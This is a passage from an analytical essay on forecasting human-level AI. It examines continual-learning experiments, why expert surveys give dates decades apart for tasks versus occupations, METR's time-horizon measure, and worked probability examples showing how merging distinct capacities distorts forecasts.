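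Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require continuous learning, and that current agents became useful when they gained the ability to write things down. Brockman replied that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from and adapts to its users. He thinks notes have worked surprisingly well. *Learning on the Job* (2026) supports part of this view, reporting that what one model had stored from its work was also useful to other models. An organisation could therefore pass experience between agents in a way it can't between employees.

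Whether notes are enough is partly an empirical question, and two studies from late 2026 provide relevant evidence. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, which builds on its earlier work. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

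These scores don't show a failure to learn. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete all five levels in about 24% of tasks and clear about 46% of levels, which almost exactly matches the best system's results. If the later levels are harder, a constant success rate could mean that the system learned something along the way. To find out, the testers would have to compare the system with a copy whose memory they wiped between levels.

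*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) made that comparison in November, though with puzzles instead of professional work. A model attempted a sequence of 200 ARC puzzles of 25 kinds, and each kind came back several times with a new grid. The model received one penalty point for each example it requested and each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. Lenton and colleagues then froze the model and tested it on new grids for the familiar kinds and on 100 unfamiliar kinds. The table shows how much lower its penalty was than that of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

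| Model and what it kept | Saving on familiar kinds | Saving on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored examples only | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, its own notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, stored examples only | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

When GLM took notes without guidance, it did worse on familiar puzzles than a simple procedure that replayed old examples. It did much better with expert guidance to save and reuse a program for each kind of puzzle. But a program for one kind of puzzle doesn't help with another, and the savings of 12% and 7% are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only changing Qwen's weights clearly made a model better at puzzles it had never seen.

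Qwen learned by imitating GLM, so some of its improvement came from having a better teacher. Lenton and colleagues checked this by having GLM write notes for Qwen, and these notes also saved little or nothing on new puzzles. The check is imperfect because the weight training corrected Qwen move by move, which is far more teaching than a set of notes provides. Most of the experiments also used small models, and none of the results in the table are for Astra, which may write and use notes much better.

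For these small models, at least, it mattered where a system stored its experience. Notes could preserve a solution, like the fact that the supplier invoices in dollars, but they didn't produce the better guesses that the employee makes in new cases. To test the claim about Astra directly, testers could give it and several new employees the same job for three months, with the same explanations, and count the corrections each needed per week. They could then change some of the duties and see who needed the fewest new corrections.

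## Forecasts: what happens when the capacities are merged

Forecasts of human-level AI range from the next few years to the next century. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The rest comes from forecasters using similar names for milestones that require different capacities.

### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about full automation of labour, reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

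The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption. It gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers' forecast for it is 69 years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment can't explain the gap, because respondents were told to ignore adoption.

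Respondents may instead have imagined different things when they read "task" and "occupation", though nobody has tested this explanation. "Task" suggests a short, separate assignment, such as translating a page, and a long list of these mostly tests breadth. "Occupation" suggests someone who joins a firm, learns how it works and copes with whatever comes up, which also requires sample-efficiency and verbal learning. AI Impacts also asked about particular occupations, including one likely to be among the last that machines could take over, so these respondents had hard cases in mind.

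The gap has since narrowed to 56 years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a newer round that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents put high-level machine intelligence at 2042 and full automation at 2098, and the researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the dates are so far apart. The answers predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

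AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines could do all tasks or occupations. Pooling makes sense if both questions ask about the same event. The resulting 55-year range is a better summary than either median, because a single year doesn't show how much the answer depends on whether the question says "tasks" or "occupations".

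### Questions with other thresholds

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two well-known questions about general AI. One concerns a "weakly general" system, which must be a single piece of software that passes several tests a typical graduate would find easy. For instance, it must hold a conversation well enough to pass a particular Turing test, and outscore three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

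These conditions require little breadth and only ordinary human performance, but the limits on exam papers and playing time require some sample-efficiency. A model pretrained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so however able such models become, the question could stay open until somebody trains a system that meets the conditions.

The question about the "first general" system requires harder tests of conversation, expert knowledge and programming than the "weakly general" question, and adds the assembly of a complicated model car. Assembling the car takes manual skill, which is not one of the five capacities, so slow progress in robotics could delay the first general system even if an AI could already do every desk job. In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one.

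The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* leaves out physical work but requires far more in all other work. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Meeting this definition takes great breadth and a high ceiling of performance. The definition is less clear about learning, because a system could fail at the same kind of task in every occupation, such as picking up a firm's unwritten habits, and still qualify if those tasks made up less than 10% of the tasks in each.

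In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it does happen, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between those years. Newspapers are likely to report the result as "experts expect AGI in 2050", which omits the condition that the agreement happens before 2100.

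A forecast of what a panel will say can also differ from a forecast of what will happen. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A reader objected that the institute had instead asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. If everyone is certain that events will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call them rapid, the answer is 23% even though nobody expects clearly rapid progress. The scenario also combines several achievements, including Pulitzer-worthy novels, cures for cancer and programming better than any human engineer's.

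| Question | Latest median | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Pass a few tests of language, mathematics and games, with limits on practice |
| Metaculus, first general AI | October 2032 | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work |
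| Full automation of labour | 2098 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |

Other forecasters choose a target within a single profession. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company developing AGI. This milestone requires a high level of skill in one occupation but doesn't directly measure ability in others, such as law or nursing. The project uses a separate term, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", for a system that at least matches the best professionals at virtually all mental work. Sarma and colleagues explain that the definition of this second term explicitly includes adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Calling both milestones AGI would merge a forecast about programming with one that covers all five capacities.

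### Separating definition from opinion

People who answer the same question differently disagree about the world, but when similar people answer different questions, much of the difference in their answers comes from the wording. Wording explains the 56-year gap between AI Impacts' two latest dates and most of the four-year gap between Metaculus's two dates.

Forecasters also have plenty of real disagreements. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the most confident quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave it at most 30%. The question is worded precisely, so different definitions can't explain the gap.

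*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found both kinds of difference. One is a difference of opinion, since 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. But only 5% of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Many of them have physical jobs, which explains part of the drop from 39% to 5%. The rest suggests that the public doesn't treat the ability to make such a discovery as a sign that AI could do their jobs. Over half of Anthropic's staff, most of whom work at computers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030.

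Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 come from questions with different thresholds, answered by different people, so nobody can say how much of the 18-year gap is due to each difference. To find out, someone would have to ask both groups both questions.

Forecasts can also refer to different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, its use in ordinary products, and its measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 might therefore both be right.

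### METR's time horizon

Many short forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a fixed success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

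p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon at a 50% success rate, and b sets how steeply success falls.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If h is exactly 16 hours, those figures imply a b of about 0.84, and the model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and have a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is only illustrative, because it lies far from the part of the curve METR can measure well. Still, an employer who needs 99% reliability shouldn't plan around the 16-hour horizon.

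The trend in the horizon tracks how well models perform on increasingly long software tasks, so it measures competence and a little breadth within software. Long tasks also require a model to learn as it goes, for example by reading unfamiliar code, but the horizon doesn't separate this learning from what the model already knew. It doesn't measure the ceiling above human level, because METR bases its scale on tasks that people have finished. Verbal learning and choice of representation can each help a model succeed, but a longer horizon doesn't show that either has improved. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so one that takes a skilled stranger eight hours is quite different from a day's work by an employee who knows the customers.

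METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to interpret for the models people most want to forecast.

A precise measure makes differences of opinion easy to see. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model will reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 2037 among the public. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, so their median answer of 2030 implies a marked slowdown. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the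 experts' year-end forecast.

Such underestimates have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. This record is a good reason to expect faster progress on measured tasks than most experts do, but a weaker reason to predict earlier dates for capacities that nobody was measuring.

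### Three errors

Merging the capacities leads to three errors: projecting one capacity but drawing conclusions about another, assuming that a system that matches people on one matches them on all, and counting the same capacity twice.

Someone who projects the time horizon to get a date for automated employees makes the first error. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 13 or 14 months. This trend supports the prediction that AI will then finish half of the self-contained software projects that take a skilled person a month. It doesn't show that AI will do a month of an employee's job, because an employee also learns what the firm wants during that month, and the trend doesn't measure such learning.

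A similar step occurs in current arguments about superintelligence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report from November 2026, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that, measured by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" matters because inferring superintelligence from faster gains on well-specified tests assumes that badly specified work will speed up too. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check how safe that assumption is.

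The AI Futures Project partly avoids this error. It uses the time horizon to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but models "research taste" (judgment about which experiments to run) as a separate ability with its own rate of improvement. Its coding estimate still depends on how well METR's tasks represent the work of a real coding team.

Treating a match with people on one capacity as the arrival of "human level" is equally risky. Astra matched people in how efficiently it played ARC-AGI-3, but a forecaster who dates human-level AI from September 2026 on that basis would also have to expect it to run an unfamiliar office by now. The same mistake can also make forecasts too slow. Someone who sees a model fail to learn an office's routines may conclude that AI is decades from human level, and so dismiss the possibility that it will soon outdo mathematicians.

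Some forecasters do keep these capacities separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years will compress six years of advancement into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to only 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. They evidently thought that other obstacles could remain even if AI excelled at such projects.

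Counting one capacity twice can make a forecast either too confident or too doubtful. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI will automate a profession by 2030, then sees three benchmark results that each favour automation by two to one. If the forecaster treats the results as independent, the odds rise to eight to one, or 89%. But if all three benchmarks test the same textbook knowledge, the results are closer to one piece of evidence, and the probability should be nearer 67%. Since scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, a long list of improving scores may be much weaker evidence than it seems.

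Forecasters become too doubtful when they list the same obstacle under several names. Someone might give AI a 50% chance of learning from little experience, a 50% chance of adapting to a new workplace and a 50% chance of mastering rare cases, and multiply these to get a 12.5% chance of all three. If adapting and mastering rare cases both depend only on learning from little experience, the chance of all three is 50%.

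### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has defined a human-level threshold for each capacity and judges how likely AI is to reach it by some date. The probabilities are 0.9 for task breadth, 0.5 for sample-efficiency, 0.8 for ceiling of performance, 0.7 for verbal learning and 0.4 for choice of representation. If the five are independent, the chance that AI reaches all of them is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10.

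If the five thresholds tend to be reached together, the chance that AI reaches them all is higher, but it can't exceed 0.4, because AI can't reach all five without reaching the least likely one. If they tend to exclude one another, the chance could be as low as zero.

If a question requires only breadth, the probability is 0.9. Two people who agree on every number above could therefore answer "Will we have AGI by then?" with 0.9 and 0.10, and each might think the other badly misinformed. A third person, who treats general intelligence as one quantity and roughly averages the five numbers, would say 0.66, which isn't the probability of any definite outcome.

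The outcomes people care about usually need some of the capacities more than others. Routine office work requires doing many kinds of task at an ordinary level and following written rules. It depends less on sample-efficiency and choice of representation, because a developer can collect many examples in advance and the firm's forms and categories already define the problem. A new job covers a narrower range of tasks, but the newcomer has to learn them from instructions and limited practice. Making discoveries can require going beyond what the best people have done and finding a better way to describe a problem, though a discovery in one field takes little breadth.

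| Outcome | Capacities it needs most | Chance if independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a broad set of familiar tests | Breadth | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Automating routine office work | Breadth, verbal learning | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Taking up a new job | Sample-efficiency, verbal learning | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Making discoveries | Ceiling, representation | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Matching people on everything | All five | 0.10 | 0.40 |

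The table simplifies each outcome. Some discoveries need no new representation, because they come from checking a vast number of candidates with a description that somebody else supplied. Some office work is full of exceptions and resembles a new job. Reliability and memory, which are not among the five capacities, could also delay any outcome except the first. The example is useful because it makes forecasters say which capacity an outcome depends on, so that evidence about that capacity can change the forecast.

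### The case for merging

Forecasters have some good reasons to treat the capacities as one. Larger models trained on more data have tended to improve at many things together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in more than 6,000 text-based work tasks derived from American descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the models' results. The models improved gradually across most tasks, which the paper calls a "rising tide". There was little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI would suddenly master narrow groups of tasks and leave others untouched. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

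Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. This strongly supports treating many tasks as one when forecasting breadth. It is weaker evidence about the other capacities, because the study covered only tasks that language models can attempt and counted minimally sufficient work as a success. An occupation can also be harder to automate than its separate tasks, because small chances of error add up over a long process.

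In the example, the chance of having all five capacities cannot exceed 0.4, even if they are perfectly correlated. The chance of an outcome can be higher if one capacity can substitute for another, because the outcome then doesn't require all five. If clear instructions can replace practice, as they did for the weaker models in Liu's hidden-rule worlds, a new job might need either sample-efficiency or verbal learning, not both. If the two are independent, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, compared with 0.35 for having both.

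However, the two arguments for merging partly conflict. The more closely the capacities rise together, the more likely a system that lacks one is to also lack the other, which could have substituted for it. With the strongest possible correlation, the chance of having at least one capacity falls from 0.85 to 0.7.

Copying is the most important substitute for sample-efficiency, because a developer can train a model once and run a million copies. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a clerical skill and a model needs 10,000 times as much, or 10 million hours. Spread over a million copies, that is 10 hours each. Teaching a million people would take a billion hours, a hundred times the model's total. A very inefficient learner could therefore be the cheaper way to get the work done. The model and the people need the same total practice at 10,000 copies, and below that number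 the model needs more.

Someone forecasting the automation of a large, standardised occupation can reasonably pay little attention to sample-efficiency. This probably applies to call centres that handle the same complaints for millions of customers, and to much programming, where automatic tests let a model practise without waiting for a person.

The capacities might also merge over time if one helped to produce the rest. An AI that was good enough at programming could speed up AI research, which might then improve sample-efficiency or choice of representation. The participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) broadly expect AI to help with programming first, then handle parts of research on its own, and eventually make scientific discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion, a period in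 which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. If he is right, a capacity that lags well behind the others now could catch up soon after. Closing the gap would still take time, though. A capacity that is eight years away at the current pace would be four years away if research doubled in speed.

### When substitution fails

Copying a model can't make up for slow learning when each workplace has to teach it something different. Suppose an office has its own procedures, which a new employee learns in 100 hours. A model that needed 10,000 times as much experience would need a million hours. An office of ten people produces about 20,000 hours of work a year, so it would need 50 years to supply that experience, and little of what the model learned would be useful in another office.

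Employers could get around some of this by writing the procedures down, which replaces practice with verbal learning. This works only if somebody can put the procedures into words and the model follows long documents reliably. Developers could also train one model on thousands of different offices, so that it learns how offices tend to differ and needs less time in a new one. This training would improve the model's sample-efficiency. The small model in the Continual-ARC experiment gained a modest version of this ability when its weights changed.

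Experience can also be scarce everywhere. A disease may have only 200 recorded patients, and a tax rule that took effect last month has produced no court decisions. Running more copies of a system doesn't add to those records. A chess program can generate more games by playing itself because the rules are known exactly, but a simulated patient behaves only as its designers think a patient would.

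AI research has a milder form of the same problem, which limits how quickly it could close the gaps between capacities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers face ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Copies of an AI researcher can run many small experiments at once, and some of the results will carry over to larger models. Finding out that a result doesn't carry over requires a full-size training run, and even a million copies would have to wait for that run to finish.
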